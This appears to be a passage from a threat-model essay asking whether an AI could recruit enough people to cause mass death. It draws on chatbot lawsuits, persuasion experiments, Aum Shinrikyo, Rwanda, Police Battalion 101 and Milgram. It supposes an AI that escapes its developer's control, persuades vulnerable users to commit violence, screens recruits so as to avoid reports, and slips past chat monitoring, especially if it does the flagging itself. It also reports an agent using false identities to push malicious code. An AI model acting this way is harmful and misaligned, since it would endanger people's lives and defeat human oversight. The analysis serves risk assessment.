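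Two other cases, both lawsuits against OpenAI, bear more directly on willingness, because the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT gave a man his reason for violence. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. Legal Newsline's *Murderer’s estate blames talks with ChatGPT for his crime* describes the lawsuits, one from her estate and one from his. His estate alleges that ChatGPT told him he was not crazy, agreed that people were trying to kill him, and said his mother's printer was monitoring him. The estate's lawyers claim that ChatGPT eventually convinced him that his mother was trying to kill him, and that he would not have killed her without ChatGPT.

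The lawyers themselves describe Soelberg as more than ready to believe all this. His mental health had deteriorated after a divorce in 2018, and he had struggled with alcohol. The lawyers were still trying to get the transcripts from the days before the killing, which would be the most important evidence of what the chatbot contributed at the end.

Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit alleges Google chatbot was behind a user's delusions and death* (2026) reports that the second man, Jonathan Gavalas, began using Google's chatbot, Gemini, in August 2025 for writing, shopping and travel plans. His family alleges that it began addressing him as a lover and convinced him that he had to free it from captivity. They say that in September it sent him, armed with knives, to intercept a truck near Miami International Airport and leave no witnesses. The truck never came, and Gavalas hurt no one else before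 he died by suicide in October.

Google replied that Gemini is designed not to encourage violence or self-harm, and that the chatbot had told Gavalas it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times. The family alleges that when he asked whether they were role-playing, Gemini said no. Both accounts could be accurate, since over a long series of chats Gemini could have given him a warning one day and a mission another.

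If the family's account is right, this is the closest of these cases to an AI recruiting someone for violence. Gavalas had no known grudge against anyone at the airport, and the chatbot gave him the target. The plan failed because the chatbot had apparently invented the truck. An AI trying to cause an attack would have to choose a real target, but it might not have to do much more to get one armed man there.

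It is hard to prove from any of these suits that a chatbot caused the violence, because plaintiffs' lawyers quote the most damaging messages, and so many people use chatbots that some will kill somebody whatever the chatbots tell them. Even at Sweden's low homicide rate for 2025, a billion chatbot users would commit more than 7,500 killings a year. In November 2026 Tom's Guide's *Man sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT helped his wife try to murder him* counted the Gates case as the tenth homicide that ChatGPT was accused of abetting in less than two years, although Gates survived. Ten accusations against thousands of expected killings can't show that chatbots have made murder more common, and they can't rule it out either, because nobody checks most killers' chats for signs of influence.

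### AI against debaters and canvassers

Experiments can separate persuasion from coincidence because researchers randomly assign who talks to an AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI models with human persuaders in four experiments, in which they tried to persuade 6,923 people over 18,978 conversations. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

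In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. Each then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further the AI moved it.

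| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. For the second experiment, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place, but they still lost by 4.1 points. The AI was especially good at persuading people who started out against a proposal. Of these, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the various human groups.

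The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It averaged 294 words per message and replied almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human reply speed and message length, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation closely predicted how persuasive it was, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

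The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with an AI or one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

When the researchers surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the first three experiments, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers could also no longer detect any effect on donations about four and a half months after the fourth experiment.

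### Why murder is a different request

These results are good evidence that AI can change minds over text better than skilled humans can, but much weaker evidence about p for murder. People risked nothing by changing a survey answer, and the donors could lose at most a pound that they had just received. Someone who agrees to kill risks prison and perhaps death, and has to overcome a strong aversion to hurting people. Most donors presumably approved of helping children before the conversation, so the AI only had to move them further in a direction they already favoured.

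A shift of 13 points can move an undecided person across the middle of the scale, but someone whose agreement with killing a stranger starts at zero would still be far from agreeing. Changes in opinion also don't reliably lead to action. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work which found that AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour could be unrelated, and that conversations full of information did less to produce political action. The AI's main strength, providing information, may therefore be of little use to a recruiter, since people who refuse to commit murder rarely lack facts about it.

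Even a small average effect could greatly increase the number of people willing to kill. Suppose readiness to kill followed a bell curve and one person in a million was ready enough to agree. If persuasion moved everyone half a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) towards agreeing, about ten in a million would agree. This assumes that the bell curve holds at its extreme end and that persuasion changes willingness to kill as it changes views on policy. No experiment has tested either assumption.

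The experiments were also short. Gavalas used Gemini for about two months, and Hackenburg and colleagues do not know whether repeated conversations would make the effects last or grow. Their participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers about public policy, so we can learn little from the results about a lonely or psychotic person who believes a chatbot loves him. Obedience experiments, in which people thought they were following instructions to hurt a stranger, are more relevant, but a person gave those instructions face to face.

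People can also refuse an AI that presses them hard. In tests that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026, an AI agent used false identities to press a software maintainer to accept malicious code, and the maintainer rejected it. Maintainers are supposed to check what strangers send them, so they may be harder to deceive than most people. Still, the agent's persistence failed even though its request was far less repugnant than murder.

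### One user in a million

If a chatbot had 1.2 billion weekly users and could persuade one in a million of them to commit violence, it would persuade 1,200 people. This rate is invented, and it is far below the rough guess of one in 700 for the teenagers whom Swedish gangs approached, because most chatbot users are not in or near a gang.

If 1,200 people killed at the rate assumed for hired attacks in Sweden, 0.2 deaths per recruit, they would kill about 240. If each killed ten, as the Örebro gunman did, they would kill 12,000. To reach a million deaths, each would have to kill more than 800.

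The AI would also have to find the persuadable users. Suppose it could recognise all of them from their messages and wrongly flagged only one in a thousand of the other users. It would flag about 1.2 million people, of whom 1,200 would be persuadable. If it then asked all 1.2 million to do something violent and one in five hundred reported the request, there would be about 2,400 reports.

Some users would tell an AI about their violent plans without being asked, as Chail did. But these people already have their own targets. Chail wanted to avenge a massacre, and Soelberg reportedly feared his mother. Redirecting such a person towards an AI's purpose might be as hard as persuading someone new.

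Many of the 1,200 would be of little use for a complicated plan. Chail described himself in his journal as having "no combat experience, average fitness". People with delusions may be easy to influence but unreliable, and few would have laboratory training or access to dangerous materials. They would also live far apart, with about six in each country if they were spread evenly across the world's countries.

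Getting recruits to act together would be harder still, because a plan that needs ten people fails if one of them doesn't turn up. The AI could recruit spares, but then more people might reveal the plan. Chail and Gavalas didn't need anyone else, yet neither carried out an attack. Chail gave up near the Queen's residence, and Gavalas went where he was told but found nothing there.

### What a company can see

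A chatbot company can examine its users' conversations, so it may discover a plan that nobody reports. According to Gold, an automated system at OpenAI flags an account, and a human reviewer then decides whether to notify the authorities. In the model's terms, this adds a witness to every conversation, even those where the user agrees to everything.

Tumbler Ridge shows how that protection can fail. OpenAI's staff had flagged the account, and the company closed it but did not call the police. In the Gavalas case, the family alleges that Google's systems flagged his account 38 times in five weeks without cutting him off, according to Black Enterprise's *Lawsuit Blames Google’s Gemini For Guiding Man In Failed ‘Mass Casualty’ Plot*. In both cases, detection did not lead to effective action. The model represents this weakness with s, the share of reports that stop a plan. After Tumbler Ridge,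 OpenAI said it had improved how it assesses threats and detects people who return after a ban.

Even poor monitoring would be a serious obstacle to a large group. Suppose monitoring led someone to intervene with only one recruit in ten, and a single intervention exposed the whole plan. A plan with one recruit would have a 90% chance of going unnoticed. With ten recruits the chance would be 35%, and with a hundred it would be less than one in 30,000.

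An AI that had escaped its developer's control and ran on other computers would not have a company reading its chats, but it would also lose the company's users and have to attract its own or contact strangers. An AI that misbehaved while still running the company's service would keep the users but would still be monitored. That monitoring would be much less reassuring if the same AI did the flagging, because human reviewers check the accounts that the automated system flags. Companies therefore have good reason to use a separate system to look for signs of recruitment, especially for plans with a single recruit, which even a careful reviewer might miss.

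## Aum Shinrikyo and how many people one attacker can kill

A plan with one recruit is hard to detect, but it can cause mass death only if that recruit can kill a great many people. By a rough estimate, hired attackers in Sweden killed 0.2 people on average, but the gangs that hired them usually wanted only particular rivals dead. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, is a better test of how many people one attacker can kill, because its leaders wanted mass death and had money, followers and trained scientists. On 20 March 1995, its members released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway. Zanders, in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, counts 13 dead and more than 5,500 injured. A fourteenth victim died in 2020.

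### A sect that wanted to hasten the apocalypse

Chizuo Matsumoto, who later called himself Shoko Asahara, founded a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s, and the sect grew out of it. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Asahara at first predicted an apocalypse that his followers could help avert. Later he taught that only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about. The last change seems to have followed the 1990 parliamentary elections, when the sect spent millions of dollars campaigning and won hardly any votes.

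Some of Aum's weapons projects were fantasies. Members visited an archive of Nikola Tesla's papers to read about earthquake machines, and the sect bought land in Australia where it hoped to find uranium. Its chemical and biological programmes were much more serious. Between 1990 and 1993 it tried several times to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in and around Tokyo, but as far as anyone knows, these attacks harmed nobody. In June 1994, members trying to kill judges in Matsumoto released sarin gas in a residential area. Seven people died at the time and an eighth in 2008.

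### Who knew, and who objected

In *Aum Shinrikyo*, Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011) studied the group's weapons programmes, largely through interviews and letters from former leaders, some of them on death row. They found that the leadership kept the weapons work to itself. Bleek reports that roughly a dozen members of the inner circle personally carried out the killings and attacks. Ordinary members helped to staff the production sites, probably often without knowing what the work was for. In the study's second edition, Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) estimate that about 100 members helped to build and run the chemical plant.

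The courts sometimes struggled to establish what these members knew. Naoko Kikuchi carried chemicals that others used in a parcel bomb, which injured a Tokyo government employee in May 1995. A district court convicted her, but an appeal court acquitted her because she might not have known what the chemicals were for. Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal in 2017.

A dozen attackers among 10,000 members is about one in 800. Asahara never asked most of the others, so this ratio doesn't estimate the willingness rate, p. The people he did ask seem to have refused very rarely. Five men released the sarin on the subway, five more drove them, and courts later convicted all ten. Ikuo Hayashi, a heart surgeon who was one of the five on the trains, testified that he had hesitated because his work as a doctor was to save lives, but he released the gas anyway.

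But these men had lived under Asahara's authority for years, and some had already killed for him. Bleek thinks that earlier crimes weakened members' inhibitions and made it hard for them to leave, since they could go to prison for those crimes. Danzig and colleagues found that the leaders persuaded, isolated or killed dissidents. In early 1989, members killed a man who had tried to leave after his best friend drowned during a ritual. It would be hard for an AI to keep that sort of control over people it had met online.

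### Why the police acted late

The police had several chances to stop the sect. In autumn 1990 they arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, but did not discover that the sect was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. In 1993 neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of its buildings in Tokyo. Officers took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

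In November 1989, Aum members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented the families of people in the sect, along with his wife and baby son. A few months later one of the murderers, Kazuaki Okazaki, fell out with Asahara and anonymously sent police a map showing where they had buried the child. Police searched but did not find the body until 1995. After the gas attack in Matsumoto, they suspected a local man who had raised the alarm and whose wife was gravely injured.

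Danzig and colleagues call the police "remarkably lax". Religious organisations had strong legal protection in Japan, and officers were wary of interfering with one. For about five years, the share of reports that led anyone to stop the sect (s in the model) was zero.

But even ineffective policing slowed the sect down. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that police activity caused the sect to shelve its weapons work several times. After the arrests in 1990, for instance, its leaders wrongly expected a raid and dismantled their facilities.

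The police finally prepared a large raid in March 1995. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, Asahara learned of it on 18 March and ordered the attack on Tokyo, probably to cause chaos and prevent the raid. Members released the sarin two days later. On 22 March the police raided the sect's buildings anyway and made hundreds of arrests.

The model assumes that the first effective report ends a plan, but plotters who find out that the police are coming may attack at once with whatever they have. Exposure can still save lives by leaving them less time to prepare. Asahara's followers had two days and might have killed far more people with months. With a contagious pathogen, though, even a hurried release could be disastrous.

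### Too few people, or too little skill?

The sect had thousands of members and needed only ten to attack the subway. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, asks why the biological programme failed despite impressive resources and dedicated personnel. It failed largely because its staff lacked practical skill. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Danzig said when his study came out. The head of the programme had done doctoral work in virology but had no such experience with bacteria. Leaders also overstated their progress.

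Bleek thinks several causes would each have been enough to make the sect fail. It probably never had an organism that could hurt anyone. Even if it had, he thinks its members would almost certainly have struggled with the later stages or made themselves ill. He blames the sect's "often bungling approach" as much as the difficulty of the task, and warns that a more careful group might do better.

The lack of skill was partly a recruitment problem too. The leaders trusted so few people with the secret that they couldn't draw on the skills of the rest of the sect. Danzig and colleagues report that they also tried and failed to recruit an engineer from outside. They had many followers and a smaller group who would kill, but very few people who were skilled, willing and trusted. This supports a modified form of the recruitment argument, in which an AI might find plenty of people who would commit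 violence but still fail to find the few specialists it needed.

### Deaths per participant

Technical difficulty doesn't limit every kind of attack so severely. The table gives the number of deaths per participant in eight well-documented attacks. Participants are the people who carried out the attack on the day, including drivers, but not planners, suppliers or others who helped beforehand. The death counts exclude the attackers.

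| Attack | Means | Deaths | Participants | Deaths per participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo subway, 1995 | Nerve agent | 14 | 10 | 1.4 |
| Anthrax letters, United States, 2001 | Bacteria sent by post | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Mumbai, 2008 | Guns, grenades and bombs | 166 | 10 | 17 |
| Utøya, Norway, 2011 | Guns | 69 | 1 | 69 |
| Nice, 2016 | Lorry | 86 | 1 | 86 |
| Germanwings Flight 9525, 2015 | Airliner crashed by its co-pilot | 149 | 1 | 149 |
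| September 11, 2001 | Four hijacked airliners | 2,977 | 19 | 157 |
| Oklahoma City, 1995 | Truck bomb | 168 | 1 | 168 |

The Utøya gunman also killed eight people in Oslo with a bomb the same day. The FBI concluded that one government scientist sent the anthrax letters, but he died before he could stand trial.

The highest figure is 120 times the lowest and more than 800 times the 0.2 deaths per recruit assumed for hired attacks in Sweden. So k, the number of deaths per helper, depends greatly on the means and the target. The two attacks with chemical or biological weapons have the lowest figures, well below those for the attacks with guns and a lorry.

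Counting helpers as well as attackers lowers the number of deaths per person. Terry Nichols helped Timothy McVeigh prepare the Oklahoma City bomb, so that attack killed 84 people for each person involved. If 100 others helped to organise the attacks of September 11, the figure falls from 157 to 25. Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people in Tokyo and eight in Matsumoto. Dividing those 22 deaths by about 110 people, the ten attackers and roughly 100 people at the chemical plant, gives 0.2 deaths per person, the same as the Swedish estimate.

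The number of helpers that matters for the recruitment argument depends on how many of them knew what the work was for. But an AI would also have had to find the helpers who didn't know, and give each of them a convincing explanation for the job.

These attacks are also among the deadliest of their kind. Many people who attempt a massacre kill few people or none, and the police stop others beforehand, so an AI could not expect its average recruit to kill 168 people. Even if it could, a million deaths would take about 6,000 recruits. At the model's invented rates, with one person in a hundred agreeing and one in five hundred reporting the request, the AI would have to approach about 600,000 people, which would lead to about 1,200 reports. The premise that each helper can kill only a limited number of people is therefore sound enough for the argument when the weapons are guns, vehicles, ordinary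 bombs or hijacked aircraft.

### Weapons that could kill a million

To kill a million people with ten helpers, an AI would need a k of 100,000. Nuclear weapons come closest of any weapons used so far. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima had killed about 140,000 people by the end of 1945, or nearly 12,000 for each of the 12 crew members on the plane that carried it. But the Manhattan Project, which made the bomb, employed about 130,000 people at its peak. The two bombs dropped on Japan killed perhaps 200,000 people, or about 1.5 for each of those workers. Most of the workers didn't know what they were making, which shows that a state can keep a very large workforce unaware of its purpose. An AI without a state would have no comparable way to obtain the factories or materials.

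A contagious disease is different because infected people spread it to others. The World Health Organization estimated that the COVID-19 pandemic led to about 14.9 million deaths in 2020 and 2021. If one person could deliberately start an epidemic on that scale, k would be in the millions.

Nobody is known to have deliberately started a pandemic, so there is no measured value of k for such an attack. Botulinum toxin does not spread between people and anthrax almost never does, so even a competent Aum Shinrikyo would not have started a pandemic with them. Most human attackers also have a strong reason to avoid a contagious weapon, since it could kill them and their families. Asahara's followers expected to survive the apocalypse, and an AI can't catch a disease, so neither would have that reason to hold back.

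### Whether AI makes one person more dangerous

An AI could raise k by helping one recruit do work that would otherwise take a team of specialists. Language models already do better than experts on some written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory problem-solving, but these tests don't measure whether a beginner can use a model's advice in a laboratory. Few studies before 2026 tested practical laboratory work, and some of those had ten or fewer participants.

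*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a much larger randomised trial. The researchers assigned 153 novices to work either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone, then compared how many in each group completed a set of laboratory tasks. They registered the design in advance, and independent judges assessed the results. In the AI group, 5.2% (about four people) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five people) in the internet-only group.

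The AI did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but the trial had too few successes to rule out a moderate benefit. When the researchers pooled the results for individual tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which runs from a slight disadvantage to more than a doubling.

About one novice in fifteen finished the sequence without AI, so some untrained people could do the work. But finishing it was not the same as making a weapon. The participants had a laboratory, and they did not have to obtain dangerous materials or hide what they were doing.

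The models are also more than a year old. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models, so the result is weak evidence about what current systems can do.

### What the developers report

AI companies assess these dangers themselves and publish the results in documents called system cards. OpenAI rates a model High if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. It rates a model Critical if it could help experts develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could complete the whole process with laboratory equipment and no human involvement. OpenAI first treated a model as High for these risks in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent. It described this as a precaution, because it had no definitive evidence that the model could give novices that help.

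Anthropic made a stronger statement in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, writing that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But it judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

Aum Shinrikyo had millions of dollars and some scientific training. If Anthropic is right, a group like it could now get substantial help from an AI that lacked safeguards. The trial by Hong and colleagues does not contradict this, because it tested novices. Safeguards are meant to stop people from misusing a model, so they would offer little protection if the model itself had escaped its developer's control and was directing the plan.

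These are the companies' own judgements, and outsiders can check them only in part. A company might understate a danger to release a product, or overstate it to seem responsible or to advertise its model's abilities. Neither statement gives a value for k. Greater help could mean a project takes five skilled people instead of ten, or that it fails a little less often.

### Why it might still take several competent people

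People who doubt that AI has changed much can point to the obstacles that remain. Someone has to obtain the materials, and suppliers may screen their customers. The laboratory work also requires skills that people learn only through practice, which biologists call tacit knowledge. An AI can explain a procedure and answer questions about it, but a recruit would still need that practice. Bleek regards spreading an agent as a further obstacle that popular accounts often overlook.

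If a plan needs several specialists, the AI has to approach people who are likely to recognise a dangerous request. Suppose one specialist in a hundred would agree to help and one in fifty would report the request, which is ten times the rate the model assumed for people in general. To find ten specialists, an AI would have to approach about 1,000. It could expect 20 reports, and the chance that nobody reported it would be about two in a billion. If it needed only one specialist, it would have to approach about 100, and the chance of no reports would be about 13%.

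These rates are invented, but they show that an AI could make an attack much more likely by reducing the number of experts required, even without persuading anyone to become more violent.

Aum Shinrikyo supports the doubters' case, but it is a single example from the 1990s, when its biologists could not ask an AI what they were doing wrong. Better advice might have corrected some of their mistakes, including their habit of going ahead without good evidence that they had produced anything dangerous. It would have helped less with a lack of practice, and Bleek's account suggests that they lacked both knowledge and practice.

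### RAND on pathogens and isolated communities

The RAND team led by Michael Vermeer considered what might happen if an AI overcame these obstacles. In Scientific American, Vermeer writes that a combination of pathogens could probably be designed to kill nearly everyone infected, and that an AI could spread them rapidly around the world. He calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat but says the scenario could not happen by accident and would be immensely challenging to carry out.

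The Sociable quotes the RAND report's list of what the AI would have to do, from acquiring and designing the pathogens to weaponising and deploying them. It would then have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves and kill the survivors. By then, the people who maintain its power stations and data centres might be dead or in hiding. The researchers could not determine whether the scenario was a likely extinction risk.

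The Existential Risk Observatory replies in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that an AI could take its time dealing with the survivors. This applies only to an AI that has already taken control, and an AI with a few recruits and one pathogen would not have done so.

Isolation is a much weaker defence against mass death than against extinction. A disease that reached only 0.1% of humanity could still infect about eight million people, and would kill a million if one in eight of them died.

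## Rwanda, Police Battalion 101 and how ordinary people came to kill

An AI would need thousands or even millions of willing helpers to kill a million people with guns or ordinary bombs. Governments have found helpers on that scale. In Rwanda in 1994, about 200,000 people took part in killing at least half a million others in roughly a hundred days, often with machetes and clubs.

### How many people took part in Rwanda

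The genocide began after the assassination of Rwanda's president, Juvénal Habyarimana, on 6 April 1994. Officials, soldiers and militias from the Hutu majority set out to exterminate the Tutsi minority and drew in many civilians. The killing ended in July, when the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a mainly Tutsi rebel army, took power.

Some officials in Rwanda's new government put the number of killers at three million, more than the entire adult Hutu population, while one researcher's lowest estimate was 25,000. The political scientist Scott Straus (2004), in *How many perpetrators were there in the Rwandan genocide?*, tried to replace these guesses with a calculation. He counted anyone who joined an attack meant to kill or seriously injure a civilian, even if they didn't hit anyone themselves, but left out people who only looted or went on patrol.

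In 2002 Straus interviewed 210 convicted prisoners in 15 prisons. All had confessed, and he picked most of them at random. He asked how many people had joined their attack and how large an area they came from. On average, an attack involved 22 people from each cellule, Rwanda's smallest administrative unit. By his count, the genocide reached 5,852 cellules, which gives 128,744 attackers.

That figure covers only one attack in each place, and the groups changed from day to day. Straus therefore raised the average to between 30 and 35 people per cellule and added 10,000 soldiers and militiamen. After a small reduction for areas with few Tutsi and areas the RPF soon captured, he estimated that there were 175,000 to 210,000 perpetrators.

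The weakest step is the increase from 22 people to 30 or 35, which adds between 47,000 and 76,000 perpetrators and is based on his judgement. He also checked his estimate against prison numbers. The government held about 110,000 prisoners on genocide charges, and courts acquitted 19% of those they tried, so about 89,000 of the prisoners were probably guilty. If an equal number of guilty people had died, fled or avoided arrest, the total would be about 178,000. That assumption is also a guess, so the check supports only the rough size of the estimate.

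Straus's range is 14% to 17% of Hutu men aged 18 to 54. That is roughly a hundred times the guess of one in 700 for the teenagers whom Swedish gangs approached. The range doesn't directly measure the willingness rate, p, because nobody knows how many men refused or were never asked. More than four in five of these men did not join an attack, even though their own government was calling for one.

### Deaths per perpetrator

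The death toll is uncertain too. Straus uses at least 500,000, the economist Thorsten Rogall uses about 800,000, and a Rwandan government census counted 1,074,017. With 200,000 perpetrators, these figures give 2.5, 4 and 5.4 deaths per perpetrator. At those rates, killing a million people would take about 190,000 to 400,000 perpetrators.

The number of people each perpetrator killed varied widely around the average. Human Rights Watch warned that no simple formula could relate killers to victims, because a soldier with a machine gun might kill hundreds of people while a group with clubs jointly killed one. The prisoners Straus interviewed admitted to an average of 0.7 killings each. He calculated that if 180,000 ordinary participants had killed at that rate, they would account for only a quarter of 500,000 deaths, and the other 20,000 perpetrators would have killed about 19 people each.

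The prisoners had reason to understate what they did, but Straus is probably right that a minority did most of the killing. An AI that copied this pattern would still need thousands of zealous, armed killers and a much larger crowd to help find and surround their victims.

### Orders, fear and neighbours

Only one of Straus's respondents said he had attacked alone, and the average attack involved 116 people. In *The Order of Genocide* (2006), which draws on the same interviews, Straus reports that the men mostly said they took part because other Hutus pressured them and because they feared both punishment if they refused and the advancing RPF. Few described a long-standing hatred of their Tutsi neighbours. The authorities had presented the killing as a duty and as self-defence in a war.

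People who have confessed to murder have an incentive to blame orders and fear, and Straus warned that their answers about motives were among the least reliable. In *Studying Perpetrators* (Straus, 2017), he later asked whether social scientists can understand acts of killing and mutilation. But Hutus did have reason to be afraid, because the killers also murdered those who refused to join them.

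Without relying on what killers said about themselves, Rogall compared villages that militias could reach easily with villages where rain had made the dirt tracks difficult. He estimated that each extra militiaman led to about seven more civilian perpetrators. The arrival of a few armed men should have made little difference if hatred alone had driven the civilians.

Reporting the plan inside Rwanda was useless, because the officials who would have received the report were often organising the killing. Reports to outsiders also failed. In January 1994 an informer told United Nations peacekeepers about hidden weapons and preparations to kill Tutsi. Their commander, Roméo Dallaire, planned to seize the weapons, but UN headquarters forbade it. If reports don't lead anyone to act, they no longer limit recruitment, and the number of helpers depends only on how many people are willing.

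### The offer at Józefów

Rwandans who refused to kill risked being killed themselves. The men of Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit in occupied Poland, did not face that risk, and most of them killed anyway. In *One Day in Jozefow*, the historian Christopher Browning (1991) reconstructed their first massacre from the interrogations of 210 former members.

The battalion had about 500 men. Most of the rank and file came from Hamburg, their average age was 39, and the army considered them too old to fight at the front. Many had been dockers, lorry drivers or clerks. About a quarter belonged to the Nazi Party. The men had all grown up before the Nazis took power, most of them in one of the cities where the party was weakest.

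On 13 July 1942, Major Wilhelm Trapp, the commander of Police Battalion 101, assembled his men in the village of Józefów. In tears, he told them they had orders to round up the Jews there, send the young men to a work camp and shoot everyone else, about 1,500 women, children and old people. He then said that any of the older men who did not feel up to it could step out. One man did, and his captain began to berate him. Trapp told the captain to be quiet, and ten or twelve others stepped out.

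They made up less than 3% of the battalion, but others got out of the shooting during the day. Some asked a sergeant for another job, some stayed near the trucks and looked busy, and some shot one or two people and could not go on. Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) estimates that 10% to 20% refused or evaded and 80% to 90% killed.

Those who refused suffered little for it. One lieutenant, who had objected the night before, avoided all further killings of Jews for months, went home to Hamburg and received a promotion. Others got extra guard duty and contempt. Browning adds that in 45 years of trials, no defendant or lawyer could document a case in which refusing to shoot unarmed civilians led to dire punishment.

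He thinks conformity explains more than obedience. A man who refused to kill left a horrible job to his comrades, the only people he could turn to in a hostile country. Most of those who refused said they were too weak to kill, which avoided accusing the others of doing wrong. Two who had civilian careers to return to said they did not need to worry about promotion in the police.

Willingness to kill also grew with practice. Men who had shot all day at Józefów found later killings easier, and some began to volunteer. They also felt little responsibility for forcing people onto trains to the Treblinka death camp, where others would do the killing. When nobody was watching, though, some men disobeyed orders to shoot people who were hiding or running away.

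*Ordinary Men* attributes at least 83,000 deaths to the battalion, which helped to shoot at least 38,000 people and deported the rest to Treblinka. That is about 166 deaths for each of its 500 men, compared with three each at Józefów. But other units did much of the shooting, and the camp's staff murdered the people who arrived by train. The toll was so high because a state had provided railways, camps and thousands of other helpers.

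### Ordinary men or ordinary Germans

Daniel Goldhagen, a political scientist, studied many of the same interrogations and reached a different conclusion in *Hitler's Willing Executioners*. He and Browning argued about it at the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum in April 1996, and the museum published their speeches in *The “Willing Executioners”/“Ordinary Men” Debate* (Goldhagen, Browning and Wieseltier, 1996).

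Goldhagen argued that ordinary Germans killed because they believed it was right. In his view, German culture had taught them since the nineteenth century that Jews were a mortal danger, and the Nazi state only had to activate that belief. He quoted a member of Battalion 101 who said that firing squads had more volunteers than they needed. He also described a death march from the Helmbrechts camp in the last weeks of the war, in which the guards killed 275 of the 580 Jewish women and none of the roughly 600 non-Jewish women. The guards had orders to stop killing prisoners, so obedience cannot explain these murders.

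Browning agreed that many of the killers acted voluntarily, but did not accept that antisemitism was a sufficient explanation. The battalion included fourteen young men from Luxembourg, who had not grown up in the culture that Goldhagen blamed. According to one German witness, they were present at every action their company carried out after Józefów. This evidence is thin, since it relies on one witness and on the fact that two Luxembourgers who later wrote about their service never mentioned Jews. Browning also described reserve policemen who interrupted a trip to the cinema to shoot a dozen or more elderly Poles in reprisal for an attack on a German.

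Goldhagen also said there was no evidence for Browning's estimate that 10% to 20% did not shoot. In reply, Browning cited Oswald Rufeisen, a Jewish survivor who passed as a Pole and worked as an interpreter for German police in the town of Mir. Rufeisen remembered that three of the 13 policemen never joined expeditions against Jews, and that nobody seemed to mind.

Goldhagen and Browning were probably each right about part of it, since the Helmbrechts murders are hard to explain without hatred and German hatred alone doesn't easily explain the Luxembourgers. Their disagreement matters for judging what an AI could do. If Goldhagen is right, people kill willingly only when they already believe terrible things about the victims, and an AI could exploit an existing hatred much more easily than create one against a group it chose. If Browning is right, loyalty to a small group can turn reluctant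 men into killers in a single morning, as long as someone with recognised authority has brought the group together.

### Milgram's shocks

The psychologist Stanley Milgram wanted to know how far people would obey an authority that did not threaten them. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes his first published experiment, with 40 men aged 20 to 50. Each played a "teacher" and believed he was giving electric shocks to a "learner" in another room whenever the learner made a mistake. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. An experimenter told the teacher to continue, up to a switch marked 450 volts.

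Before the experiment, Milgram asked a group of Yale students to predict the result, and on average they said about 1% of the teachers would go to the end. Of the 40 teachers, 26 did (65%). The students knew what people ought to do but were very bad at predicting p, and anyone who is confident that people would refuse an AI could be making the same mistake.

Milgram then changed the conditions. The results in the table come from Browning and from *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes* (2026), a paper on chatbots that summarises the experiments.

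| Condition | Share who went to the end |
|---|---|
| Learner in another room | 65% |
| Learner in the same room | 40% |
| Teacher has to force the learner's hand onto a metal plate | 30% |
| Experimenter leaves the room | about 20% |
| Two other "teachers", both actors, refuse to go on | 10% |
| Two experimenters disagree | about 0% |
| Someone else gives the shocks and the participant only assists | nearly all |

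An AI would usually have to give its orders from a distance. When Milgram's experimenter left the room and gave instructions by telephone, most participants stopped, and many of the others secretly gave weaker shocks than he asked for. But most people in a large plan would only have to assist, and nearly all of Milgram's participants were willing to do that.

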